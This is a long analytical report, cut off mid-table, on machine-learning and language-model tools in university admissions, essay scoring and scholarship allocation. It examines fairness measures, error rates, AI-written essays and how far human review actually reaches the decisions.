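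The researchers built four kinds of model: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. The 27 inputs covered grades, test scores, family circumstances and the student's high school. The main results leave out students with missing data, so they cover fewer than 15,244 people. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the students, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 30 random splits. Accuracy averaged 77%, with no significant difference between the models. Predicting that every student would earn a degree would have been correct for 72% of White students.

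The table gives the random forest's error rates, along with the share of each group that earned a degree.

| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |

The false negative rates for Black and Hispanic students were well above those for White and Asian students. The American Educational Research Association's press release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024) says that the models incorrectly predict failure for Black students 19% of the time. This means 19% of the Black students who graduated, or about 11% of all Black students in the data.

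In the study by Gándara and colleagues, the groups differ more in the type of error the model made than in the number of errors. The model more often wrongly predicted that Black and Hispanic graduates would not finish, and that White and Asian students who didn't finish would graduate. The paper concludes that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true of students who graduated. When the table's columns are combined, however, the predictions are correct for about 75% of Black students, 76% of Hispanic students and 73% of White students. These figures are rough and slightly below the average accuracy in the paper.

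The same numbers can support different conclusions about bias, depending on the standard used. Predictions of success were right between 76% and 83% of the time in all four groups. Predictions of failure were wrong for about 47% of the White students who received them and 26% of the Black students who did. The model looks biased against Black graduates if the standard is equal error rates, but its predictions of failure were least reliable for White students.

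The consequences depend on how a university uses the predictions. In admissions, false predictions of failure would keep out Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If a university used the same predictions to decide who gets tutoring, those students would receive help they may not need. Gándara and Anahideh point out that White and Asian students at real risk of failing could then miss out on that help.

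The researchers built the models themselves, so the study doesn't measure the errors of any system a university has used. Its students would now be about 40, and colleges and their students have changed since they attended. According to Gándara and Anahideh, the inputs also included first-year college grades and credits earned, which an admissions office wouldn't have. The study is good evidence that ordinary methods and common inputs can produce large racial differences in errors, but a university would have to test its own model to learn how large the differences are in that model.

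### First-term grades in Japan

The pattern can differ for other groups and in other countries. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues studied 2,457 students who entered a private Japanese university in 2016 or 2017. Their models predicted which students would have a first-term grade average below 2.0, and 19% of the students did. The models used school grades, the ranking of the student's high school, personal details and tests that the university gave just after enrolment.

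Japanese universities rarely record race or family income, so the researchers classed students as at risk if they met at least two of four criteria: being male, belonging to one department, coming from a low-ranking high school, or having entered through a route for athletes and people with cultural talents. Among the 315 at-risk students, 42% had a low average, compared with 16% of the others.

Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.71 for the at-risk group and 0.75 for everyone else. Gradient-boosted trees showed a similar but smaller gap. A random forest did better for the at-risk group, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that the researchers discounted this result. Part of the gap may come from how they defined the groups. At-risk students share characteristics that the model uses to distinguish between people, so those characteristics are less useful within that group.

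The two better-calibrated models underestimated the chance of poor grades for some at-risk students whose records suggested little risk, so an office using these predictions to offer support would overlook those students. Yanagiura and colleagues then added 33 scores for skills such as planning and teamwork. Accuracy improved slightly, but the models still underestimated these students' risk. The American models erred in the opposite direction, with predictions that were too pessimistic about disadvantaged graduates.

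### A test maker's report on test scores

In *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (2025), Edgar Sanchez compared models with and without race as an input. Sanchez is a researcher at ACT, which makes the ACT entrance test, so the company has an interest in the report's findings on test scores. The study covered 4,711 students from the high-school class of 2021 at ten public institutions in one southern state. It left out students with missing information, including the quarter of the original group who hadn't given their family income.

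The five models predicted whether a student would have a first-year average of C or better. Three used logistic regression with race, other background inputs, and either school grades, ACT scores or both. A fourth used grades and scores without race. The fifth used gradient-boosted trees with the same inputs as the fourth, and its training data was reweighted so that underrepresented groups would count proportionately.

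Sanchez compared groups on five measures: accuracy, recall, false positive rate, precision and the share of students predicted to succeed. For each measure, Sanchez divided a group's result by that of a reference group, such as White students or those from families earning over $100,000. Borrowing from the 80% rule, the report treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable.

The model that used only ACT scores was the fairest overall, and the one that used only school grades was the least fair. The main concerns were about African American and low-income students. Leaving out race barely changed accuracy, which was 83.2% without it and 82.9% with it. The gradient-boosted model was no more accurate, and its gaps for African American students tended to be larger. Sanchez recommends using grades and test scores together, even though the ACT-only model was fairer.

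The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 83% of the test students earned at least a C. Predicting success for everybody would therefore have been about as accurate as any of these models, which predicted it for roughly 95% of students. When a model predicts success for nearly everyone, most of the ratios between groups will be close to 1. A selective university choosing a tenth of its applicants can't assume that the groups would look so similar at its cut-off. The report also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of about 0.2. The precision and recall it reports would give about 0.9, so the published F1 scores can't support its claim that the model without race scores best.

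The 80% rule is also lenient when applied to recall. In the study by Gándara and colleagues, the random forest correctly predicted success for 81% of Black graduates and 88% of White graduates. The ratio of 0.92 passes easily, although the false negative rate was more than 50% higher for Black graduates. The false positive rates, 33% and 65%, have a ratio of about 0.51, which would fail. Universities commissioning a fairness test should ask for the error rates, because a table of passes and fails can hide differences of this size.

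### Treating similar applicants alike

None of these tests measures whether two similar people get the same decision. In *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Lee and Lim (2024) compared how consistently models and human experts treated similar applicants, using 870 profiles from one university's admissions cycle. The profiles contained exam results, answers to personal questions and leadership experience. They used BERT, a language model, to turn the text into lists of numbers, which they then used to find the five profiles most similar to each applicant's.

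If yᵢ is 1 when applicant i gets a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the average decision for the five similar applicants, then

consistency = 1 − average of |yᵢ − mᵢ|.

Suppose an applicant gets an offer and three of the five similar applicants do too. Then mᵢ is 0.6 and the gap is 0.4, because two of the five got a different result.

| Decision-maker | Admission recommendation | Final offer |
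|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56% | 60% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 75% | 75% |
| Bi-LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 81% | 78% |

On average, human experts gave a different final result to two of the five applicants most similar to the one they were judging. If half the pool received offers, tossing a coin would score about 50% for consistency, so the experts' scores are very low.

However, the models had an advantage on this test because they made their decisions from the same numbers that defined similarity. Human readers may have noticed real differences between applicants that BERT's numbers missed. The test set was also small, with only 87 people, a tenth of the profiles. A model could get a perfect consistency score by admitting everyone, or by rejecting every applicant from a particular school, so a high score doesn't show that its decisions are good. Liu and colleagues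 suggest using models to flag possible inconsistencies for a second look, which their results support better than replacing the readers.

It is harder to decide which applicants should count as similar, since two people with the same test score may have had different amounts of coaching. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) uses college admissions to argue that an admissions panel should first agree on which factors lie outside an applicant's control and how these affect applications. The panel could then build those assumptions into a comparison of either individuals or groups. For instance, if it thinks poor schooling lowered an applicant's grades, it might compare her with people who had higher grades from better schools.

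### Changing the data, the training or the cut-offs

A university that finds unequal errors can change the training data, how the model learns or the decisions it makes afterwards. Removing race is the simplest change to the data, but it made rankings less stable for most applicants in the American admissions study by Lee and colleagues. Removing race may also leave errors unequal. Gándara and colleagues cite work by Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) at a large American research university, where racial gaps in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the models used characteristics such as race.

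Gándara and colleagues tested two methods that change the data. Reweighting, which gives more influence to successful students from disadvantaged groups, barely helped. This suggests that a shortage of such students in the data was not the main problem. The other method adjusts inputs such as native language and family composition so that they reveal less about race. It reduced the gaps, particularly for Black students, but did not remove them.

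Methods that change how the model is trained worked better. One, which repeatedly reweights the training examples to meet a fairness constraint, reduced bias against Black and Hispanic students on all four of the study's measures. Another, which trains a second model to correct the first, reduced the differences in error rates but not in selection rates, and its results varied more across splits of the data. Gándara and Anahideh report that methods of this kind cut the false negative rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. The second method also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, which is surprisingly large for a fairness correction.

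No method removed every gap, partly because no imperfect model could have met every standard at once with base rates ranging from 56% to 73%. The methods also needed two groups, so the researchers had to combine White and Asian students into one and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into the other. Closing the gap between these combined groups can leave gaps inside them. The data also included little about factors such as campus climate and family support, which may matter more for some students than for others.

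Elzayn and Goldin found the expected trade-off when they applied standard corrections to COMPAS, the criminal-justice records that Cooper and colleagues also used. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness rose because the methods also made the model less accurate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports a similar trade-off in its admissions example, where equalising recall brought the groups' acceptance rates closer together but widened the difference in precision.

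Changing cut-offs is often the only option for a university that buys its software, since the vendor controls the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six corrections that a college could make without access to the model's workings. They built a model from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario to predict which new students would complete their programmes, then treated it as if they couldn't open it. One correction set separate cut-offs so that the model would predict success for half of every group, whatever the group's actual completion rate. Others changed borderline predictions according to the student's group.

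The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers implemented them to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were a minority in these data but had the highest predicted success rates, so group size was a poor guide to who needed help. The corrections also worked poorly for very small groups. Only 154 students had no recorded gender or a gender other than male or female, which was too few for reliable adjustments.

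McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on a college's dashboard converge while some groups' errors stay the same or get worse. Their model was a stand-in for the vendor's and predicted the success of enrolled students, so the exact results may not carry over to admissions. But a college that relies on a vendor's fairness score should also count how many people in each group the system makes wrong predictions about.

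Separate cut-offs are also hard to defend in public. Sanchez decided against them, partly because the Supreme Court had ruled out using race in admissions, and partly because different thresholds for men and women or for poorer students would be difficult to justify. That left reweighting as the main fairness correction in the ACT report's gradient-boosted model, so we can infer little from reweighting's poor results about what stronger corrections could do.

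### Quotas for scholarship holders in France

*A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (2025) notes that fairness standards can show that a result is uneven without specifying whom a university should admit. A quota is an explicit decision rule that works with any ranking, whether a model or a committee produced it.

France introduced quotas for scholarship holders in 2018 on Parcoursup, its central admissions platform. French scholarships depend on family income, so the policy doesn't use race. Each programme has to make a minimum share of its offers to scholarship holders:

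quota = share of scholarship holders among applicants + 2 percentage points, with a minimum of 5%.

If scholarship holders are 180 of 1,000 applicants and the programme makes 500 offers, at least 100 must go to them. At that minimum, their selection rate is 56%, compared with 49% for everyone else, so the rule requires slightly more than equal selection rates. A programme that already makes enough offers to scholarship holders doesn't have to change anything.

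In *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, Gleyo (2025) compared admissions from 2014 to 2017, under the previous platform, with those from 2018 to 2020. Gleyo used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in results for scholarship holders and subtracts the change for similar students without scholarships. Gleyo measured a programme's prestige by the average school-leaving exam scores of its admitted students.

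Before the quotas, scholarship holders from the general academic track ranked slightly lower on waiting lists than comparable students without scholarships. After the quotas were introduced, their chances of admission improved substantially relative to those students, and they entered slightly more prestigious programmes, an effect that lasted. The quotas had no robust effect on whether scholarship holders entered higher education, so the policy mainly changed where they studied.

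Gleyo also found no robust change in scholarship holders' behaviour. They did not apply to more ambitious programmes or get better grades in their final school exams, and neither did the high achievers among them. It also made no difference when students could see the quota for each programme in 2020, having known in 2018 and 2019 only that quotas existed. These results contradict reports by France's national audit office and Parcoursup's own ethics committee, which had suggested that the quotas strongly encouraged applications.

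The effect is modest partly because the quota depends on who applies. A prestigious programme that attracts few scholarship holders gets a low quota, and the quota stays low if students don't change where they apply. Gleyo found no sign that this design increased segregation, as some critics had feared it would. In simulations using 2016 data, the extra two percentage points nearly doubled the number of scholarship holders who changed programmes, so a larger bonus might have had a larger effect.

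The number of scholarship holders grew each year, so the groups before and after 2018 may not be fully comparable. The platform also changed in the year the quotas began, and if the new platform affected scholarship holders differently, the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the quotas. The study doesn't follow students into their degrees, so it can't show whether those who gained places did as well as those they replaced. A quota also leaves the order within each group unchanged, so if the ranking is wrong about which scholarship holders would do best, the reserved places will go to the wrong students.

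## Scoring essays and applications with language models

A ranking may put applicants in the wrong order partly because it leaves out what they write. Essays are hard to turn into numbers, and GRADE, for example, did not use the statement of purpose. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can score an essay by following written marking instructions, and a university can then use the score like a grade or a test result.

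### How a language model scores an essay

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University's Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship reviewed the 3,000 or so applications it received for 2026. Staff first removed ineligible applicants using fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average of 3.2. They then had a language model score the statements of purpose of the remaining applicants, who numbered about 1,200.

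The model needed a rubric, a written guide to what earns each mark. Purdue's covered six qualities, including initiative and problem solving, each scored from 0 to 3. An earlier rubric had used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm". The model did much better after staff replaced these with criteria anyone could check in the text, such as whether the applicant had applied for competitive opportunities. Such criteria make scores easier to check, but they can also change what a programme rewards. For example, applicants gained credit for mentioning particular departments or faculty at Purdue, which any applicant can do.

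The programme's coordinator then scored about nine sample statements, three each at a high, medium and low level. Staff gave these to the model as examples and adjusted the prompt, the instructions sent with each statement, until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. The model had to score each quality and give a reason that covered good and bad points and quoted the statement. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, took about 14 seconds per statement, and scoring the whole batch cost $25.

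A university with thousands of scored essays can train a language model on them, adjusting the model so that its scores come closer to those of past readers. Those readers' scores are the target variable.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, instructed a language model to score essays from applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The model scored each essay on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and commitment to public service. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers used those ratings to weight the seven qualities. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings and so accounted for about half of the variation in them.

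Correlation can hide a model that is consistently too harsh. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) / (average squared gap expected if the scores were unrelated).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If a model scored every essay exactly three points below the human reader, and both sets of scores had a standard deviation of two points, the correlation would be perfect but kappa would be only 0.47.

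Purdue did not calculate kappa or formally compare the model with human graders. The match on nine statements is little evidence of how well the model scored the other 1,190 or so, because staff had adjusted the prompt to produce it. Aggarwal and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. The highest and lowest of the three scores differed on average by about two points or less on statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or above, and by four points or more on those it scored below 10. The researchers found GPT-4o inconsistent on weaker statements and GPT-5-mini inadequate for the task. They had not yet checked whether any of the models treated some groups of applicants worse than others.

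### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech applicants write four short-answer essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the system introduced for 2025–26, one person and one language model score each essay, and a second person needs to read it only if the scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff then decide based on the whole application. According to Gecker, the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

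Invented scores show how the rule works. Suppose all five essays in the table deserve a 9.

| Essay | Person | Model | Gap | Does a second person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | No |
| B | 5 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 7 | 5 | 2 | No |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |

The new rule catches the errors in B, where the reader was tired, and C, where the model made a mistake. The old rule would have missed both, because a four-point gap did not require a third reader. But the new rule misses D and E, where the reader and the model both score too low, by the same four points in E.

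Shared errors are a particular risk when a model learns from past readers. If those readers undervalued plain writing, or stories about working in a family shop, the model may do so too. The reader and the model would then agree more often without being more accurate. Suppose each one's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and let r be the correlation between the errors. The gap between the scores then has a standard deviation of

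1.5 × √(2 × (1 − r)).

If the errors are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the two scores will differ by more than two points on about 35% of essays. If the correlation between the errors is 0.8, that share falls to about 3.5%. The lower figure would look much better in an annual report, even though the average of the two scores would be less accurate.

The main benefit is saved time. The previous year's record number of applicants would have written about 230,000 essays. Gecker reports that a person takes two minutes to read each one, so removing one reader saves roughly 7,700 hours, close to the 8,000 that the university claims. For every 10% of essays that need a second human reader, the saving would fall by about 770 hours, though the old system also needed some third readings. The university expected to send decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual.

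Virginia Tech says it developed the model over three years with its own researchers and rigorously tested it for accuracy and fairness. Louis Hickman, who studies machine learning in the psychology department, leads the team. But neither the announcement nor the accompanying FAQ includes results from those tests. The university also doesn't appear to have published results from the first cycle or plans for 2026–27. The most useful figures would be the share of essays that went to a second person and how often that person supported the first reader's score or the model's, broken down by group. To find errors that the first reader and the model both made, the university would also have to send a random sample of essays on which they agreed, like D and E, to another reader who could see neither score.

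### Essay and transcript data at North Carolina

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used essay scoring software since 2019, according to *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) in The Daily Tar Heel, the university's student newspaper. The software, Project Essay Grade, is made by a local company called Measurement Incorporated and uses an approach that predates today's chatbots. It measures characteristics of an essay and predicts the score a person would give, based on the scores human graders gave to essays with similar characteristics. The company trains it on the work of its own most accurate graders, so its scores may reflect their standards more than those of UNC's admissions staff.

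In The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), UNC calls the automated essay score an additional data point that reviewers use to validate their own scoring, and says that an evaluator reads every essay. EdScoop, a technology news site, reports that the scores run from one to four. UNC's reader guidelines for 2022–23 list the automated score as one of several used to reach a decision. The newspaper's first report, copied in the AI Incident Database, notes that UNC did not answer a question about how much the score influences the outcome. UNC rated the essay "very important" in its published admissions data for 2023–24.

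After complaints from applicants and parents, UNC changed its website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about applicants' Common Application essays and school transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application. The new wording is more open, but applicants still can't tell from it whether a low grammar score could lead to rejection.

NC State uses AI to summarise key facts from the application and transcript, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. A person then reads the essay and the full application. What the summary omits can influence that reading, and there is no AI score to compare with a human reader's.

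### Whether readers follow the score

All of these universities say people make the decisions. How much that protects applicants depends on whether readers see the model's output first, how long they spend on the file, and what happens when they disagree. These details also matter to any university with a legal duty of human oversight.

At Purdue, the coordinator reviewed about 1,200 scored statements in about four hours, an average of 12 seconds each. Even the shortest, at about 500 words, take roughly two minutes to read, so the coordinator can't have read more than a fraction of the statements in full. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the quoted excerpts made this pace possible by letting the coordinator check a score without rereading the whole statement. However, checking the excerpts won't reveal strengths that the model missed. The coordinator also reviewed the statements from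 highest to lowest score, so the weaker ones, on which the three models disagreed most, came last.

The researchers call human review essential and say human judgement remained central to all selection decisions. That seems implausible for the applicants near the bottom. If the coordinator judged the strongest applicants carefully, that would have left less than 12 seconds for each of the others.

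The trial by Lee, Alvero and colleagues is more reassuring, because it made no detectable difference which of two models' scores admissions officers saw. This is good evidence that those officers did not simply follow the score. But the trial had no group of officers who saw no score, so it can't show whether seeing one changes decisions. The two models were also about equally accurate, and if they usually gave similar scores, officers had little difference to react to. The officers were also judging whole applications, so they had more evidence to weigh against the score than someone scoring a single short essay in two minutes.

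A disagreement rule could add to the pressure. Suppose a reader at Virginia Tech thinks an essay deserves a 5 but can see that the model gave it an 8. The reader could avoid a second reading, and any discussion of who was right, by recording a 6. This problem arises only if readers can see the model's score before they enter their own, and the university doesn't say whether they can.

To measure how a model's score affects the readers who are supposed to check it, a university could hide the score from them on a random half of its essays. If the readers' scores were closer to the model's on the essays where they could see its score, the model would be influencing them.

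### Four models as the admissions committee

A language model can also judge the whole application. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested how models would use an applicant's background if they made the decision themselves. They created 30,000 imaginary applicants, using published Common Application figures to make the links between income, grades and activities realistic. Each profile included grades, test scores, activities, school type and postcode, and showed whether the applicant had a low-income fee waiver and whether they would be the first in their family to attend college. The profiles had no essays.

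The researchers told each model that it was on the admissions committee of one of 60 real American colleges and asked it to admit or reject applicants. They tested Qwen2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in versions small enough to run on modest hardware. Academic performance had a strong effect, but the models also favoured poorer applicants over others who performed equally well. Excluding Llama, which rejected nearly everyone, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87, depending on the model, when the prompt left out the college's exact acceptance rate. For an applicant with a 20% chance of admission, that would raise the chance to between about 32% and 59%.

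The models slightly preferred applicants from richer postcodes and private schools. They seem to have favoured disadvantaged applicants mainly because of the two explicit labels, which are a crude way to account for someone's circumstances. A poor applicant who hadn't claimed a fee waiver would benefit much less.

The researchers then asked for a short explanation with each decision. In their summary, they report that this amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but the detailed results are mixed. More decisions on poorer applicants switched from rejection to admission, but the effects of a fee waiver and of being first in the family to attend college were generally smaller than without explanations. Llama began admitting a plausible share of applicants once it had to give reasons. The clearest finding is that a small change to the prompt can affect who gets in. When the researchers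 gave Gemma each college's exact acceptance rate, the share it admitted at moderately selective colleges fell from 74% to 33%.

A university that wants to help poorer applicants might welcome the direction of this bias, but the model it bought, rather than the university itself, would determine the size of the preference. The four models all date from 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters each. Nghiem and colleagues warn that models of other sizes and families may behave differently. The Purdue trial used newer models, including GPT-5.2, but didn't test how they treated richer and poorer applicants, so its results don't show whether the bias persists. A university would need to repeat the audit on the exact model and prompt it planned to use, and again whenever either changed.

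### Essays written with AI

Applicants can also use language models to write their essays. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied requires five essays, and since 2023 applicants have had to certify that they did not use generative AI. The researchers ran the essays from 7,462 applications through GPTZero, a commercial detection tool, and counted only those it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost none from before ChatGPT's release. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one flagged essay. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

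*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) found much lower use at an American medical school. The study used the same tool but a looser standard, counting an essay if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% chance of being entirely human-written. By this measure, AI had probably contributed to 12.3% of a sample of personal statements from 2023–24, compared with 2.7% in 2021–22. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the medical figure comes from an earlier year and covers one essay per person, whereas the master's applicants had five chances to be flagged.

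Nearly all of the 2.7% must have been false alarms, because those applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, the school would wrongly flag more than 130 of the 5,055 applications it received in 2023–24 if none of the applicants had used AI. The tool also rated writing by applicants who needed a visa as less likely to be human. These applicants may have used AI more, or the detector may be more likely to mistake second-language English for AI writing. Isley and colleagues found no sign of this error in their data, but Spies and colleagues advise against using detectors on individual applicants in a live admissions cycle.

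### A penalty for sounding like a machine

Using AI did not help the master's applicants get in. In 2023 and 2024, the chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After adjusting for several hundred characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimated a penalty of 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user. When they compared essays of similar quality, that figure rose to about 6 points, because AI had improved the writing and so offset part of the penalty. The researchers can't rule out the effect of unmeasured differences between users and non-users.

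The programme had not screened essays with a detector, so any penalty must have come from readers. In an experiment, admissions officers' judgements of whether essays were AI-written had an AUC of 0.70. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for quality. After controlling for the officers' suspicions, the researchers found no clear difference in ratings between essays GPTZero classed as AI-written and the rest. GPTZero classed nearly a third of the suspected essays as human-written, so some honest applicants probably lost marks for their style.

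Spies and colleagues found no link between signs of AI use and whether applicants to the medical school were interviewed or accepted. However, their analysis included only 79 accepted applicants, too few to rule out a penalty as large as the one seen in the master's programme.

Using AI may harm poorer applicants more than others. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, analysed 81,663 applications to a selective American university from five admissions cycles ending in 2023–24. They compared each essay's wording with that of essays from before ChatGPT and essays they generated using GPT-4o. In 2023–24, the estimated share of AI text averaged 10% for applicants with fee waivers and 8% for others. The same method estimated a share of 3 to 5% in essays from before ChatGPT was available, so the real shares are probably lower.

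When an essay's estimated AI share was 13%, the odds of being admitted or waitlisted were 22% lower for applicants with fee waivers and 11% lower for others, compared with similar applicants whose essays showed no sign of AI. The gap between the two groups' success rates also widened, from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points. Lee, Borchers and colleagues caution against blaming AI for this. The same cycle was the first after the Supreme Court's ruling on race in admissions, and the groups had already begun to diverge in 2022, probably because of test-optional policies. Applicants who relied heavily on AI may also have had weaker applications in ways the data didn't record.

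Students with less help could plausibly use AI less skilfully, though. Anderson (2026), who has taught writing to low-income applicants who would be the first in their families to attend college, reports in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that some of them now study how chatbots write to avoid sounding like them. The Common Application treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their ideas. Someone applying to five colleges may face five policies, often without knowing how any of the colleges checks for AI use.

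### What an essay score still measures

Essay scores always reflected a mixture of ability, effort and help, and readers had to guess how much each contributed. Richer families could pay for coaching, and earlier research that Lee, Borchers and colleagues cite found a strong relationship between family income and the content and style of essays.

AI has further weakened the link between applicants and their writing, but more for some qualities than others. Isley and colleagues found large improvements in grammar, style and clarity after ChatGPT appeared, and smaller ones in voice, leadership, commitment to public service and how well essays answered the question. Software that mainly scores grammar and style, as UNC describes its own, therefore measures the qualities applicants can now most easily get from a chatbot. Scores for what applicants have done should be more reliable when a reader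 can check the details elsewhere in the file.

Polished prose has also become a less reliable clue to an applicant's background. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) used classifiers trained on real applicants' essays to test essays written by several older language models. The classifiers attributed 74 to 90% of the AI essays to people with college-educated parents, although only about half of the real applicants had such parents. They attributed 60 to 95% to private-school students, who made up about 15% of the real pool. A poorer applicant who copies from such a model may lose the details that would have helped a reader understand her circumstances.

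This also creates a problem for scoring models trained on old essays. If clear prose was associated with high scores in 2021, a model may keep rewarding it in 2026, when almost anyone can produce it. Human readers seem to have become more suspicious. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, essays that officers thought very likely to be AI-written also got lower automated scores, but the officers marked them down further. At Virginia Tech, a gap like this between the human and automated scores could trigger a second reading, although the second reader may share the first one's suspicion.

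Some universities now ask for fewer essays. The College Investor counts at least six that dropped their supplementary essays for 2026–27, including Georgia Tech and UNC, and reports that only Tulane has publicly cited generative AI as a reason. UNC's notice, quoted in College Transitions' *2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays* (2026), says the aim is to simplify the process. UNC is keeping the Common Application essay, which its software scores. The University of Georgia's *Changes for the 2027 Freshman Application* explains that staff compared reading one essay with reading two and felt that the second added little.

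Caltech applicants who submit a research project now upload it to a chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty members review the recording. Admissions director Ashley Pallie told Gecker that the aim is to see whether students can "claim this research intellectually". The interview is harder to fake than an essay, though it may favour people who are comfortable talking to a camera.

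## Allocating scholarships and student grants

A strong essay score can help an applicant win a scholarship as well as a place. Merit scholarships, need-based aid and tuition discounts have different purposes, so a model built for one can do harm when used for another.

When the number of merit scholarships is fixed, the worst mistake is choosing a weaker candidate over a stronger one, so the provider needs high precision at the top of the ranking. In need-based aid, the worst mistake is classifying a poor student as rich, because she may have to give up her place. Classifying a rich student as poor wastes money, which leaves less for other students if the budget is fixed.

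When a college offers a scholarship as a discount to attract students, it needs to know how much the award would change each student's chance of enrolling. A model can accurately predict who will enrol without estimating this effect. For example, two applicants might each have a 50% chance of enrolling without an award, but $10,000 might raise one applicant's chance to 80% and leave the other's unchanged.

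### A scholarship prototype in Nairobi

For a master's thesis at Strathmore University in Nairobi, *Deep Learning Tool for Higher Learning Scholarship Award Decisions*, Nyambura (2025) built a prototype that uses information about both merit and need. It is a neural network trained to predict which applicants would win a scholarship. The training data came from "INSPIRE Scholarship 2022-23", a file on the dataset-sharing website Kaggle. It covered applicants' qualifications, marks, household income, gender, disability and sports, and whether each had received an award.

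The tool's reported accuracy of 93% measures agreement with the past awards in that file. As with GRADE in Texas, it doesn't show whether the winners were the strongest candidates. Because the tool combines marks and income into one score, a high score could reflect either academic promise or low income.

The 93% accuracy comes from a test on 9,716 records, half of them from winners. The tool found 4,638 of the 4,858 winners and wrongly selected 463 of the 4,858 other applicants, so 91% of the applicants it selected were winners (its precision). Nyambura also ran five separate tests, each time training the model on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth. Accuracy was still around 90%, but precision for winners was only 10 to 12%.

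These results are consistent if few applicants won, and the second set implies that only around 1% had. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 deserve an award. With the error rates from the first test, the tool would select about 95 of the 100 and about 940 others, so roughly nine in ten of its selections would be wrong.

The equal numbers in the first test suggest that Nyambura balanced the two groups beforehand. If Nyambura did this by copying winners' records, or generating similar ones, before setting the test data aside, some winners in the test would have had copies or near-copies in the training data, and even the 93% would be too high.

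The type of network is also an odd choice. Convolutional networks became popular for images because they look for patterns among neighbouring values, and neighbouring pixels are related, but the columns in a table of applicants could be in any order. Nyambura writes that the tool outperformed every model in the thesis's review, but the review includes a random forest that also reached 93%, and accuracy figures from different datasets aren't comparable.

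Much of the other research in the review also tries to reproduce past awards or eligibility decisions, in one case with simulated data. An exception is a 2020 study in which, according to Nyambura, Aulck and colleagues set out to raise enrolment through the allocation of scholarships and succeeded. This is evidence about scholarships as discounts to attract students, but a provider of merit scholarships would want to know whether the people a model picks in a working programme do better than those a committee would have picked. Nyambura mentions no such comparison in summaries of five earlier studies.

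A university could compare successful and unsuccessful candidates more easily for scholarships than for admissions, because many candidates who miss out on a scholarship enrol anyway and so have grades. It would have to allow for the effect of the money, since a winner may do better because she doesn't need a part-time job. Awarding some scholarships by lottery among borderline candidates would help to measure that effect.

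### How a forecast becomes an offer

Enrolment management software can repeat the earlier discount calculation for many different amounts. For each possible award a, it estimates P(a), the chance that a student enrols if offered that amount. If the full price is T, then

expected net tuition = P(a) × (T − a).

The software can then recommend the award with the highest result. In a hypothetical example, a college charges $50,000 and has admitted two equally qualified students. One is a man whose family can easily afford the full price, but he has offers from other colleges. The other is a woman whose family can afford about $10,000.

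| Award | His chance of enrolling | Expected net tuition from him | Her chance of enrolling | Expected net tuition from her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $5,000 | 2% | $1,000 |
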